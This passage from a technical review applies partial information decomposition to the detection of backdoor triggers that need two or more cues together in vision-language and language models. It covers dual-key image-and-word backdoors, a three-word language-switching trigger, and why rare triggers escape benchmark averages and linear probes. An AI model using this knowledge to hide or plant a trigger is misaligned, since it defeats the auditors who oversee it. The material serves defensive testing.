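| ScienceQA (science questions with diagrams) | 0.01 | 0.16 | 1.67 |
| VQA (questions about photographs) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| MOSEI (emotion in videos) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| MIMIC (hospital records) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.41 |

All the bounds hold, but most are too wide to be very useful. The lower bound is clearly above zero only for sarcasm. Liang and colleagues also convert the bounds into predictions of how accurate a multimodal model could be, but the upper prediction for sarcasm is 163%, which is above the maximum possible accuracy of 100%.

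The values in the middle column are uncertain too. The paper's text gives ENRICO a synergy of 0.34 bits, a third of the value in its table. It also gives 4.92 bits for VQA 2.0, a later version of the photograph dataset, compared with 0.05 bits for VQA in the table. The versions differ, but a hundredfold gap probably comes from how the researchers grouped the inputs and answers. A synergy value from one of these studies therefore isn't a safe reference for another.

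### Comparing estimates with human judgement

In *Multimodal Fusion Interactions*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) asked 12 people to annotate 50 items from each of five datasets. Three saw both modalities and the correct label, and rated redundancy, unique information and synergy directly. Three others answered from one modality or from both, and no one answered the same item under more than one of these conditions. The remaining six answered from one modality, then said whether seeing the other changed their mind.

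The researchers used the annotators' answers to calculate information in bits, treating the guess from each single modality as a source and the answer from both as the target. The target is again the label, but here it is the label as the annotators understood it.

| Dataset | Direct synergy rating, 0 to 5 | Bits, different people | Bits, same person |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA 2.0 | 4.97 | 4.46 | 3.98 |
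| CLEVR (questions about drawn shapes) | 4.76 | 4.10 | 4.50 |
| MOSEI | 1.51 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| UR-FUNNY | 2.39 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| MUSTARD | 2.08 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

All three methods found much higher synergy in the two question-answering datasets than in the three video datasets. The annotators who rated synergy directly had an overall agreement of 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, but within each video dataset their agreement was between −0.07 and −0.03. A search for triggers depends on individual items, and the annotators could only tell which datasets were synergistic.

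One disagreement was about what synergy means. For questions about pictures, one annotator consistently rated the picture as the main source of unique information, because they thought the question only tells you where to look. The other two rated the same items as synergistic.

The converted values probably overstate synergy, because 50 items per dataset are too few to avoid the sampling bias described earlier. Even for sarcasm, rated from 0 to 3, the sample-size rule from Lorenz and colleagues requires 256 items (4 × 4 × 4²) if the ratings are whole numbers.

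### How vision-language models use pictures

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, use the model's own output as the target. They tested 26 models, with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters, on four multiple-choice benchmarks. For each item, the method works as follows:

1. Give the model the picture and the question, and record the probability of each option.
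2. Replace the internal representation of the question with random noise of the same average and spread, and record the probabilities again.
3. Restore the question and do the same with the picture.
4. If the options together have less than 30% of the model's total probability, treat the answer as a uniform guess.
5. Pass the three sets of probabilities and a summary of each input to BATCH, the neural estimator of BROJA described earlier.

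The correct answers play no part in this calculation, only in measuring accuracy afterwards.

Synergy made up the larger part of the information on MMBench, which tests general visual reasoning, and POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in the picture. Information unique to the text dominated on Reefknot, which tests how well models identify relations between objects, and PMC-VQA, which uses medical images. Across models, the rank correlation between synergy and accuracy was about 0.75 on both MMBench and POPE, and 0.36 and 0.43 on the other two.

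In *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with 20 models and two more benchmarks. MMStar, whose designers chose questions that need the picture, fell into the high-synergy group. MMMU, which covers university subjects, fell into the group that relies on text. The table shows four of their models.

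| Model | Synergy, MMBench | Unique to text, MMBench | Accuracy with and without the picture | Synergy, MMMU | Unique to text, MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 1.47 | 0.29 | 91.3%, 78.5% | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 1.10 | 0.63 | 85.4%, 74.2% | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Cambrian 34B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 79.6%, 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.15 | 1.78 | 84.1%, 83.2% | 0.02 | 1.90 |

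Synergy differs as much between model families as between tasks. Gemma 3 27B is about as accurate on MMBench as Qwen2.5-VL 7B but has a seventh of the synergy.

The meaning of synergy here depends on the masking. When noise replaces the question, the model has no information about what option B stands for, so the picture alone provides almost no information about which letter the model will choose. On the multiple-choice benchmarks other than POPE, Fang and colleagues found at most about 0.05 bits from the picture alone, counting both unique and redundant information. Nearly everything the picture contributes must therefore appear as synergy, whether the model reasons about the picture and question together or only uses the question to locate the answer in the picture. One advantage is that the choice of redundancy measure hardly matters, because nonnegative measures can differ by at most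 about 0.05 bits.

The POPE figures are less reliable. A yes-or-no answer has at most 1 bit of entropy, but the four parts that Fang and colleagues report add up to more than 1 bit for 16 of the 20 models, and to 1.38 bits for Gemma 3 12B. They also report 0.18 to 0.42 bits of redundancy. Xiu and colleagues suggest that seeing an object and reading its name can each confirm that it is there, but a model given only the image has no information about which object the question names.

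### Removing the picture

Both groups checked their estimates by removing the image and measuring the drop in accuracy. In Xiu and colleagues' tests, the rank correlation between synergy and this drop was 0.81 on MMBench and 0.74 on POPE, but only 0.46 on Reefknot and 0.40 on PMC-VQA. In Fang and colleagues' tests, it was at least 0.80 on the three high-synergy benchmarks and between 0.32 and 0.42 on the rest. The total information had almost no correlation with the drop (at most 0.12 in either direction), so the decomposition does add something that the total doesn't capture.

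The test is not fully independent of the synergy estimates, though. When the picture alone provides almost no information, synergy is roughly the information lost when noise replaces the picture, and accuracy without the picture measures much the same change. The result shows that the estimates reflect a real dependence on the picture, but not that they identify a particular way of combining it with the text.

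Scores for single items are harder to interpret. Xiu and colleagues describe a question that asks the model to identify Massachusetts on a map. Gemma 3 favoured Vermont when given only the text and answered correctly when it also had the map, yet the estimated synergy was zero. They interpret this as the picture overriding a mistaken guess instead of combining with the text. This is a problem for testers, because an image trigger might also override the answer suggested by the text.

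### Video, sound and a third modality

Some models take video, sound and text. A full decomposition with three sources would have 18 parts, so Fang and colleagues keep the text fixed and decompose only what video and sound add:

I(Y; V, A | T) = Unique(video) + Unique(sound) + Redundancy + Synergy

Y is the model's answer, V the video, A the sound and T the text. This treats the question as context for the video and sound, not as a separate source.

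Three models answered questions about music videos, with 1,800 questions in each of three groups. Answering the first group requires mainly sound, the second mainly vision, and the third both, such as whether the violin is playing the higher pitch. Even in the third group, synergy was only 0.21 to 0.32 bits, compared with 1.25 to 1.42 bits unique to video and 0.55 to 0.65 bits unique to sound. Removing the sound reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni 7B on these questions from 62% to 58%. Swapping videos between questions hurt performance more than swapping soundtracks.

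The amounts are again doubtful. The prompts offer at most four options, so the parts should total at most 2 bits, but for Qwen2.5-Omni 7B they add up to 2.39. The ranking of the parts is more believable because it fits the effects of removing and swapping inputs.

Synergy also depended on the question asked about the same video and sound. Replacing the question about pitch with "Which instrument is being played?" greatly reduced it. The instruction can therefore act as a third cue, so a tester should calculate a separate score for each instruction.

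### Training on the decomposition

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning*, build the decomposition into the model itself, with the correct label as the target. Their method splits what the model extracts from each modality into a part that predicts the label on its own and a remainder. It then separates the predictive parts into shared and unique components, and combines the remainders into a synergy component. The model makes a separate prediction from each component, and a small network weights these predictions for each example.

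On CREMA-D, a dataset for recognising emotions from faces and voices, this method reached 77.0% accuracy. Ordinary joint training reached 72.6%, and combining separately trained models reached 74.9%. On two question-answering datasets, Yang and colleagues measured "synergy" as the share of items that the model gets right with both modalities and wrong with either one alone:

| Method | VQA 2.0 | CLEVR |
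|---|---|---|
| Separate models, combined | 0% | 0% |
| Joint training | 9.48% | 7.53% |
| Training on the decomposition | 11.44% | 9.69% |

This figure counts items rather than measuring information, so it isn't comparable with the figures in bits. But it suggests a test for triggers. A tester could count the inputs on which a harmful behaviour occurs with both modalities and disappears when either is removed. This takes three runs per input, needs no redundancy measure and distinguishes AND from OR, but it requires inputs that contain the trigger.

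Yang and colleagues stress that dataset averages hide large differences between examples. Fang and colleagues tried to use those differences by scoring 3,000 training examples for Qwen2.5-VL 7B. They tripled the weight of 389 that seemed to have unused potential for synergy and halved the weight of 746 that relied mostly on text. Accuracy on MMStar rose to 64.3%, compared with 62.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 63.0% when they chose examples by a simpler measure of how much the picture helped. The same procedure reduced Gemma 3 12B's accuracy from 56.2% to 54.3%.

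The scores Fang and colleagues give individual examples don't have a settled definition. Each score depends on the other examples in its batch, so they average it over 50 random batches. Calculating the scores from the text side instead of the picture side gives a similar but not identical ranking, with a correlation of 0.87. That is good enough for adjusting training weights, where a few misplaced examples do little harm, but it is much weaker support for concluding that a particular input contains a trigger.

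### Why a trigger doesn't stand out

A model that answers questions about pictures should have high synergy, so an image-and-text trigger would have to show up as a difference from a clean reference. The trigger's effect on a benchmark average can be tiny.

Suppose a clean model averages 1.10 bits of synergy per input, like Qwen2.5-VL 7B on MMBench, and a trigger appears in one of 10,000 inputs. If the trigger makes the model choose one of four equally common options, that answer carries 2 bits of information. Even if all of it counts as synergy, the new average is

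(9,999 × 1.10 + 2) / 10,000 = 1.10009 bits

If the model instead gives an answer that it never gives otherwise, that answer carries log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, bits of information, and the average rises to about 1.1012 bits.

Harmless changes in synergy are much larger than these two shifts. When Fang and colleagues repeated the same fine-tuning, the synergy of Qwen2.5-VL 7B on MMStar varied with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.04 bits, at least 16 times the larger shift. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average from 1.15 to 1.20 bits, and their reweighted version raised it to 1.36. To move the average by the same 0.05 bits as ordinary fine-tuning, the trigger would have to appear in almost 6% of inputs if it produced a common answer, or a little under 1% if it produced a new one.

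A real benchmark is even less likely to reveal the trigger. The four test sets that Xiu and colleagues used for their final estimates contain 2,871 items in total. If one input in 10,000 had the trigger, there would be a 75% chance that none of these items had it. An attacker's private patch wouldn't be in a public benchmark, so the backdoor wouldn't change the average as long as the model behaves normally on clean inputs.

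Adding a suspected trigger to more inputs doesn't necessarily raise the joint information from picture and text either. Suppose a clean model always gives a definite answer and uses four options equally often. The table shows the joint information, in bits, when a trigger forces one fixed answer.

| Share of inputs with the trigger | Fixed answer is one of the four options | Fixed answer is new |
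|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| 25% | 1.88 | 2.31 |
| 50% | 1.55 | 2 |
| All | 0 | 0 |

A model that gives the same answer to every picture and question isn't using either. If a trigger causes this behaviour, a tester who added it to every input would see all the synergy disappear, and an alarm that reacts only to increases in synergy would miss the drop.

The choice of reference model also matters. The clean models that Fang and colleagues tested on MMBench range from 0.05 to 1.47 bits of synergy, so a model from a different family or of a different size is no use for comparison. An earlier version of the same model may also mislead. Xiu and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, and found almost no synergy until the stage that trains it to follow instructions about pictures, when synergy rose sharply. An auditor who compared the model before and after that stage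 would find a large increase even if there were no backdoor. The best reference is a model trained the same way on clean data, but an outside auditor seldom has one.

A designed test avoids most of this problem by using the patch and the word as sources and the suspect behaviour as the target. The model's ordinary use of pictures is then the same in all four combinations of patch and word, present or absent, so an irrelevant patch and word should have almost no synergy. The best dual-key backdoor from Walmer and colleagues activates 0.3% of the time with the patch alone. Assuming it never activates when both cues are absent, the synergy is between 0.16 and 0.45 bits. This is well below the 1.10 bits of a normal model on MMBench, but it is a much clearer warning because the reference value in the designed test is close to zero.

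This works less well when the cues have meaning. If a question asks whether there is a dog and the picture contains one, the model should say "yes". If all the other questions and pictures in the test call for "no", the "yes" output is a perfect AND of a word and an object. A search over many words and objects would find many of these harmless combinations. The tester can remove them by choosing a target that is never a correct answer, such as revealing hidden instructions, or by checking whether a trusted model responds the same way.

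Scoring inputs one at a time doesn't solve the problem of rare triggers. An input with 2 bits of synergy is unremarkable in a model that averages 1.10 bits. An answer that carries 13.3 bits would stand out, but the tester could find it more easily by listing the answers that the model almost never gives. If no test input contains the trigger, the tester has to search for the trigger itself, for example by trying to reconstruct it from the model.

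## Measuring synergy inside a language model

A patch in a picture and a word in a question can only trigger a behaviour together if the model combines them somewhere in its computation. Researchers with access to the model's weights can record that computation and use the model's internal components, instead of the cues, as the sources in the decomposition.

Most language models are stacks of layers. Each layer updates the hidden state, a long list of numbers at each token's position. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and then a small neural network called an MLP transforms the hidden state at each position separately.

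The target differs between studies. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) measures the information that the current activity of two heads gives about their activity at the next token. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) measures the information that two parts of a written chain of reasoning give about the final answer. Neither study uses an unwanted behaviour as the target, so neither tests for triggers.

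### A synergistic core in the middle layers

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues gave several open models 60 prompts, from grammar corrections to short stories, and had them write 100 tokens in response to each. At every token they recorded the size of each head's output as a single number. For DeepSeek V2 Lite they used experts instead of heads. (Experts are alternative MLPs, and the model uses only a few of them for each token.)

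They then applied integrated information decomposition, which extends PID to systems that change over time. It sorts the information by how the two heads hold it at the current token and again by how they hold it at the next. Each sorting has four categories, which gives 16 parts in total. They used two of these parts, the information that is synergistic at both tokens and the information that is redundant at both. For each head, they averaged each of these two quantities over all the pairs that include it. The head's score is its rank for synergy minus its rank for redundancy.

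In the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, synergy was highest relative to redundancy in the middle layers, which Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the synergistic core. In Pythia-1B, a model with public training checkpoints, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually.

They also intervened on the components:

- Switching off heads in order of synergy changed the model's next-token probabilities more than switching them off in random order.
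- Adding noise to the most synergistic 25% of heads reduced accuracy on a mathematics benchmark more than adding it to random heads. Noise in the most redundant heads did the least damage.
- Reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B worked best when it updated only the most synergistic half of the heads. Over five runs per condition, the advantage was about 1.4 times the spread between runs compared with random heads, and about 5 times compared with redundant heads.
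- Supervised training, in which the model imitates worked solutions, showed no significant difference between the three choices.

These interventions are good evidence that the score identifies important heads, but weaker evidence that those heads combine information, because heads that don't interact can also score high. Suppose the states of two independent heads are fair bits that never change. Their next state copies both bits, as in the two-bit copy example. Under Williams and Beer's redundancy measure, which the study specifies, all 2 bits of information count as synergistic at both times and none as redundant at both times. The other parts, some of them negative, cancel out. MMI gives the same result. A high score could therefore mean that a head carries a steady signal of its own, and damaging such a head would also do more harm than damaging one that has duplicates.

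*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied the same pairwise method to Qwen3-8B and again found the highest scores in the middle layers. In Gemma 3 12B, removing high-scoring heads reduced accuracy the most and removing low-scoring heads reduced it the least. Scores for the MLPs alone rose more gradually with depth, so the location of the core depends partly on which components are included.

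Another limitation, which Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method records only the size of a head's output. It would miss a trigger that completely changes what a head writes into the hidden state but not the size of that output.

### Emergence, and why the studies stop at pairs

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue that researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" too loosely for anyone to compare or dispute their claims. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system's parts carry synergistic information about the outcome. Anyone claiming emergence would have to name the parts, the target, the time step and the redundancy measure, and compare the result with a suitable null.

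Stating these choices would make claims easier to check, but positive synergy alone is weak evidence that only a combination of cues triggers a behaviour. The earlier additive pattern would also have positive synergy, even though neither cue changes the effect of the other.

Riedl and Rosas also acknowledge that a full decomposition is intractable for six or more variables. They say the synergistic-core results therefore reflect interactions between pairs, and in their guidelines they call this kind of analysis "blind to high-order" effects. For example, it would miss an outcome that depended on the parity of three heads. TinyLlama, a small model with 704 heads, has 247,456 pairs and about 58 million triples.

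Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, examined triples of heads within single layers and reports that all of them were redundant. The data were records of which tokens each head attended to most in 500 mathematics problems. In the first layer of BERT, an older language model, nearly every pair of heads appeared to share 6.215 nats of information. This is the natural logarithm of 500, the highest value that 500 examples can give. If each head's record is different for every problem, even unrelated heads will appear to share this much information and every triple will look redundant, so the result is not evidence about how the heads interact.

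"Synergy" can also mean something else in this literature. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) classifies some heads in multimodal models as synergy heads, but states that its synergy score is not a true measure of synergy.

### Decomposing written reasoning

Halder and colleagues wanted to find steps in a model's reasoning that repeat earlier work. They used the current step and all the steps before it as the sources. In a simple test, the steps were 3x and 2y and the answer was 3x + 2y, with x and y chosen at random. The information was mostly synergistic, because the answer requires both steps. When they added random errors to one step, the synergy and that step's unique information both fell.

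A decomposition needs many examples of the same reasoning, so another model, usually GPT-4o-mini, rewrote each problem and its solution up to 50 times with different numbers. Halder and colleagues sorted embeddings of the steps and answers into 10 clusters each, then estimated BROJA with CVX. They score a step as

Repetition = Redundancy − η × max(Unique information in the current step, Synergy)

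where η is at least 1. A positive score marks the step as repetitive. On a benchmark with labelled redundant steps, this method was 61.91% accurate, compared with 51.60% for the similarity between embeddings and 48.38% for an earlier information measure.

The number of repetitive steps also had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.95 with the length of the reasoning, across three models and two sets of problems. High correlations are partly to be expected, because longer reasoning usually has more steps to count and the correlations use averages over groups of similar length. More usefully, a model trained on less repetitive reasoning wrote shorter solutions at similar accuracy, though choosing the shorter solutions directly might have had much the same effect.

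The synergy estimates are doubtful. With 10 clusters for each variable, the rule from Lorenz and colleagues requires 4,000 examples, 80 times the number the method usually has. In one problem with 1,000 examples, going from 10 to 20 clusters raised the synergy at one step from 0.12 to 0.34 bits, while redundancy rose only from 0.36 to 0.50 bits. Finer clusters preserve more real information, but sampling bias could also explain this pattern.

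Positive synergy between two pieces of text is not enough to show that they support a conclusion together. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) used MMI to measure the information that two premises give about a claim. Real premises had an average synergy of 0.32 bits per token, less than the 0.51 for randomly shuffled premises, which served as a null.

Even with perfect estimates, this method would describe the text and not the computation that produced it. Most of the examples also come from a different model than the one being studied.

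### What happens to a combined trigger further in

In the earlier example of a perfect AND with equal cells, an early layer could compute the AND with one simple operation:

A = max(0, cue 1 + cue 2 − 1)

A is 1 when both cues are present and 0 otherwise. From this layer on, A alone determines the behaviour.

| Sources | First source alone | Second source alone | Both | Synergy under MMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
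| Cue 1 and cue 2 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.5 |
| Cue 1 and A | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0 |

Once we know A, cue 1 adds nothing, so every measure without negative parts gives zero synergy in the second row. The 0.5 bits of synergy between the cues have become 0.5 bits of unique information in A. A tester who looks for synergistic pairs of components in later layers could therefore miss the trigger, even though a single feature reveals it.

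In a real model, A would probably be a direction in the hidden state, meaning a weighted sum of its numbers. A tester can look for such a direction with a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold.

A linear probe could detect the AND of two cues before the model has computed it. If the hidden state at one position encodes each cue separately as 0 or 1, their sum reaches 2 only when both are present, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model has combined them. But no threshold on a weighted sum of the two cues can compute their XOR, so a linear probe for XOR works only after some layer has combined the cues.

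Zhang and colleagues found evidence of this change using patterns of repeated words. "Cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" follow the same pattern. The pattern depends on which words match, not on any one word. Linear probes trained to recognise the patterns in one vocabulary were most accurate on the other vocabulary in the middle layers. The words themselves became harder to identify around the same depth.

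### The circuit of a three-word trigger

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces a planted trigger through Gaperon-8B, an open model with 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. When three particular Latin words follow an English text, the model switches to French 98.9% of the time.

Their main method was activation patching. They ran the model with the trigger and saved its internal values, then ran it again with noise in place of the trigger. During the second run, they restored one saved value at a time to measure how much of the preference for French each component could bring back.

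| Layers | What happens to the trigger | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 7 | Attention heads assemble it at the last position | Restoring the hidden state there brings back more of the effect with each layer |
| 8 to 30 | The signal stays at that position | Corrupting the hidden state there removes the effect |
| 31 | The MLP turns the signal into French | Restoring this MLP alone brings back about 62% of the effect |

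The early assembly and the later single carrier fit the prediction. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), which studied the same model family earlier, also found that the trigger forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. Assembly involves many attention heads. No single head restored more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together restored 20–25%, so an analysis of pairs of heads would probably not single out any pair.

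However, Kulumba and colleagues never tested the model with only one or two of the words, so they haven't shown that the trigger is an AND. Five of the six word orders cause the switch at least 96% of the time, and the complete reversal causes it 69.8% of the time. Scrambling the nine tokens that make up the words nearly always prevents it. They suggest that heads first detect each word and then add up the results. In that case, the last position may carry something like a count of the words, and a later layer may apply the threshold. One direction would still be enough to carry the count.

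The experiments also identify a single position, but the hidden state there has 4,096 numbers, so they do not identify a single direction. The last position holds the trigger's final token and is where the model predicts the next word, so corrupting it would probably disrupt the switch in any case. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* provides more direct evidence for a single direction in other backdoored models. Adding one vector at one point in the model raised the activation rate on clean inputs to nearly 100%, and another intervention with the same vector reduced it to nearly zero on triggered inputs.

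### When a simple probe is enough

Kulumba and colleagues also trained linear probes to distinguish ordinary French from English. On triggered prompts, these probes classified the activations as English through most of the middle and late layers, even though the signal that would produce French was already present. They suggest that this signal is at right angles to the model's usual direction for French, but acknowledge that this direction is poorly defined in those layers.

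For a tester, the more practical explanation is that the probes learned the wrong distinction. Kulumba and colleagues didn't train a probe on prompts with and without the trigger, but such a probe might well find the signal. Its training data should include prompts with only some of the cues. Otherwise the probe could learn to recognise a single word and give false alarms whenever that word appeared alone.

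Deliberate evasion can also defeat a simple probe. Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) found in *Now You (Still) See Me* that hidden information can move into synergistic form, where probes miss it, and that narrower test inputs make it detectable again.

The main obstacle is getting triggered examples. Without them, a tester has nothing to label as triggered when training a probe, even if the model represents the trigger as a single direction that would be easy to learn. A tester who has such examples already knows at least one form of the trigger, and can use a probe to watch for other wordings that produce the same internal signal.

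## Other ways to find combined triggers

Methods for finding combined triggers differ mainly in what the tester has to know beforehand. If the tester already suspects two particular cues, they only need to measure four activation rates, with neither cue, each cue alone, and both together. A tester who instead has one prompt that sets off the behaviour can examine its parts to find the cause. Without either starting point, the tester has to search a long list of candidates, recover the trigger from the model itself, or settle for blocking suspicious inputs.

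### Two suspected cues

The interaction contrast is the activation rate with both cues, minus the rate with each cue alone, plus the rate with neither:

Contrast = p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀

The first subscript is 1 if cue 1 is present, and the second is 1 if cue 2 is present. The contrast is zero when the effects of the cues are additive. For "instantly" and "frankly" it is 1.00 − 0.013 − 0.017 + 0.01 = 0.98, again assuming a rate of 1% with neither word.

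Epidemiologists use the contrast to study diseases with several causes, and they also have a stricter test. They call a set of conditions a sufficient cause if the disease always follows when all of them are present. VanderWeele and Robins (2008), in *Empirical and counterfactual conditions for sufficient cause interactions*, derived tests for whether some sufficient cause includes both exposures, without assuming that an exposure can only raise the risk. For two cues, the condition is

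p₁₁ > p₁₀ + p₀₁

Counting prompts shows why this works. Suppose the tester runs every base prompt in all four versions, and a share p₁₁ of prompts activate with both cues, p₁₀ with cue 1 alone and p₀₁ with cue 2 alone. Of the prompts that activate with both cues, those that also activate with a single cue make up at most p₁₀ + p₀₁ of all prompts. The rest need both cues, and their share is at least p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁. For "instantly" and "frankly", this lower bound is 97%.

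| Pattern | Contrast | Rate with both, minus the single-cue rates |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect AND | 1 | 1 |
| "Instantly" and "frankly" | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| AND that works half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "James" and "Bond" | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Additive (0, 50%, 50%, 100%) | 0 | 0 |
| OR | −1 | −1 |
| XOR | −2 | −2 |

Both measures separate AND from OR, which have the same synergy. They also rank the weak AND above the additive pattern, while most synergy scores rank the additive pattern higher. Unlike synergy, they don't depend on how often each cue appears, as long as the tester can measure all four rates.

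The stricter test also deals with relabelling. *Testing for Mechanistic Interactions in Long-Term Follow-Up Studies* lists four ways two exposures can interact: the cause may require both to be present, both to be absent, only the first to be present, or only the second. The stricter test is specific to the case where both must be present. Of the eight truth tables that share AND's synergy, four also have a contrast of 1, but only AND passes the stricter test. Outside those eight, the only table that passes is the one where the behaviour occurs when the cues are both present or both absent, which a tester would notice on clean prompts.

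A result of zero is harder to interpret. In the additive pattern, half of the prompts might respond only to cue 1 and the other half only to cue 2, or half might need both cues while the other half respond to either. Both cases produce the same four rates, but in the second, half of the prompts have a combined trigger.

*General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures* (VanderWeele and Richardson, 2012) explains that epidemiologists observe each person under only one combination of exposures. They therefore can't directly tell who would respond only to both exposures together. A tester can run the same base prompt with neither cue, with each cue alone and with both, then count the prompts that trigger the behaviour only when both cues are present. This works best with random sampling switched off, since otherwise the same prompt can give different answers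 on different runs.

"James" and "Bond" are a borderline case. *Interaction 2023* (2023) distinguishes additive interaction, which the contrast measures, from multiplicative interaction, which compares ratios. Each word alone roughly doubles the baseline error rate of 21%. If these ratios multiplied, the full name would produce an error rate of about 83%, close to the measured 87%. The words therefore interact clearly on the additive scale but hardly at all on the multiplicative one. The stricter test doesn't depend on the scale because it concerns individual prompts, but here it guarantees only that about 3% of them need both words. Confirming such a small margin would take more than 2,000 prompts in each cell.

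If we also assume that adding a word never prevents the behaviour, the contrast equals the share of prompts that need both words minus the share for which either word alone is enough, so at least 24% of prompts must need both. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* applies the same kind of assumption to medical treatments. The assumption is less safe for language models, where an extra word can disrupt a trigger.

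VanderWeele and Richardson extend the theory to any number of causes. By the same counting argument, a three-cue trigger must exist if the rate with all three cues present exceeds the sum of the three rates measured with one cue missing. Kulumba and colleagues studied a trigger made of three Latin words. Measuring the rate for each pair of those words could therefore show whether the trigger needs all three.

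### One prompt that activates

A tester sometimes learns from a user's complaint that a prompt activates the behaviour, but not why. The simplest approach is to delete one word at a time and run the model again. If the trigger is an AND of several cues, deleting any one of them stops the behaviour, so finding them all in a 100-word prompt takes 100 further runs, however many there are.

Adding cues one at a time misses an AND. Deleting them one at a time can instead miss an OR, because when both cues are in the prompt, the behaviour still occurs if only one is deleted.

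For mixtures of the two, the tester needs a measure that covers groups of cues. The Harsanyi interaction, which researchers also call an AND interaction, extends the contrast to a group S of any size:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

The sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself. Here v(T) is the activation rate when the prompt contains only the cues in T, and |S| and |T| are the numbers of cues in S and T. For two cues, the sum is the interaction contrast. If the behaviour is a perfect AND of any number of cues, the interaction is 1 for that group of cues and 0 for every other group.

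The Shapley interaction is a weighted average of the contrast for two cues, taken over every setting of the remaining cues. The weights come from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players.

| Pattern with three cues | Harsanyi, cues 1 and 2 | Harsanyi, all three | Shapley, cues 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND of cues 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND of all three | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
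| Any one cue is enough | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Any two cues are enough | 1 | −2 | 0 |

The last row shows a weakness of averaging. When cue 3 is absent, cues 1 and 2 trigger the behaviour only together, so their contrast is 1. When cue 3 is present, either of them is enough, so the contrast is −1. The average is zero, and a tester who ranked pairs by Shapley interaction would overlook all three pairs. Harsanyi interactions distinguish the two cases, but computing them exactly requires running every subset, which for 20 words means more than a million prompts.

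Sparse methods reduce the number of runs by assuming that only a few groups of words matter. In *SPEX* (2025), Kang, Butler and colleagues mask chosen subsets of an input, record the model's output each time and solve for a short list of interactions. This handles inputs with about 1,000 parts, but takes tens of thousands of runs. *ProxySPEX* (2025), from much of the same team, needs about a tenth as many. It fits decision trees to the outputs and extracts the interactions from the trees.

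ProxySPEX also assumes that important large groups usually come with important smaller ones. Combined triggers fit this assumption. Write x as 1 when a cue is absent and −1 when it is present, the coding that SPEX's mathematics uses. Then

AND = ¼ (1 − x₁ − x₂ + x₁x₂)

XOR = ½ (1 − x₁x₂)

In an AND, the single-cue terms are as large as the pair term, so a search can follow them to the pair. An XOR has no single-cue terms, so it would be harder to find.

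These methods explain one input at a time. If the input doesn't contain the whole trigger, they have no triggered behaviour to explain, because masking parts of the input will never produce it.

### A list of candidate cues

A tester who has no prompt that activates the behaviour has to create one. Testing every pair of 1,000 candidate words takes 499,500 prompts if each prompt tests one pair, as in the earlier count, but a prompt with 50 candidate words tests 1,225 pairs at once.

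Software testers have the same problem when a program fails only under a particular combination of settings. Their solution is a covering array, a set of test cases in which every combination of values for any two settings occurs at least once. Four prompts are enough for three cues:

| Prompt | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Cue 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
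| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. But no prompt contains all three cues, so this array would miss behaviour triggered only when all three appear together. Catching that behaviour requires an array that covers triples of cues.

The number of prompts in a covering array grows very slowly as cues are added. For 1,000 yes-or-no cues, the smallest array that covers every pair has 14 prompts. Covering every triple takes at most 158, because the expected number of missing combinations in 158 random prompts is below one. If a prompt triggers the behaviour, the tester can delete words from it to find the trigger.

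However, each prompt contains about half of the candidates, or 500 words, which may disrupt the trigger. Just 20 extra words between "James" and "Bond" halved the error rate. Position also matters, because "instantly" works only in the instruction and "frankly" only in the message, so a tester would have to treat each word in each place as a separate cue. That raises the number of cues to 2,000 and the array to only 15 prompts, but nobody knows whether misplaced copies of the words would suppress the backdoor.

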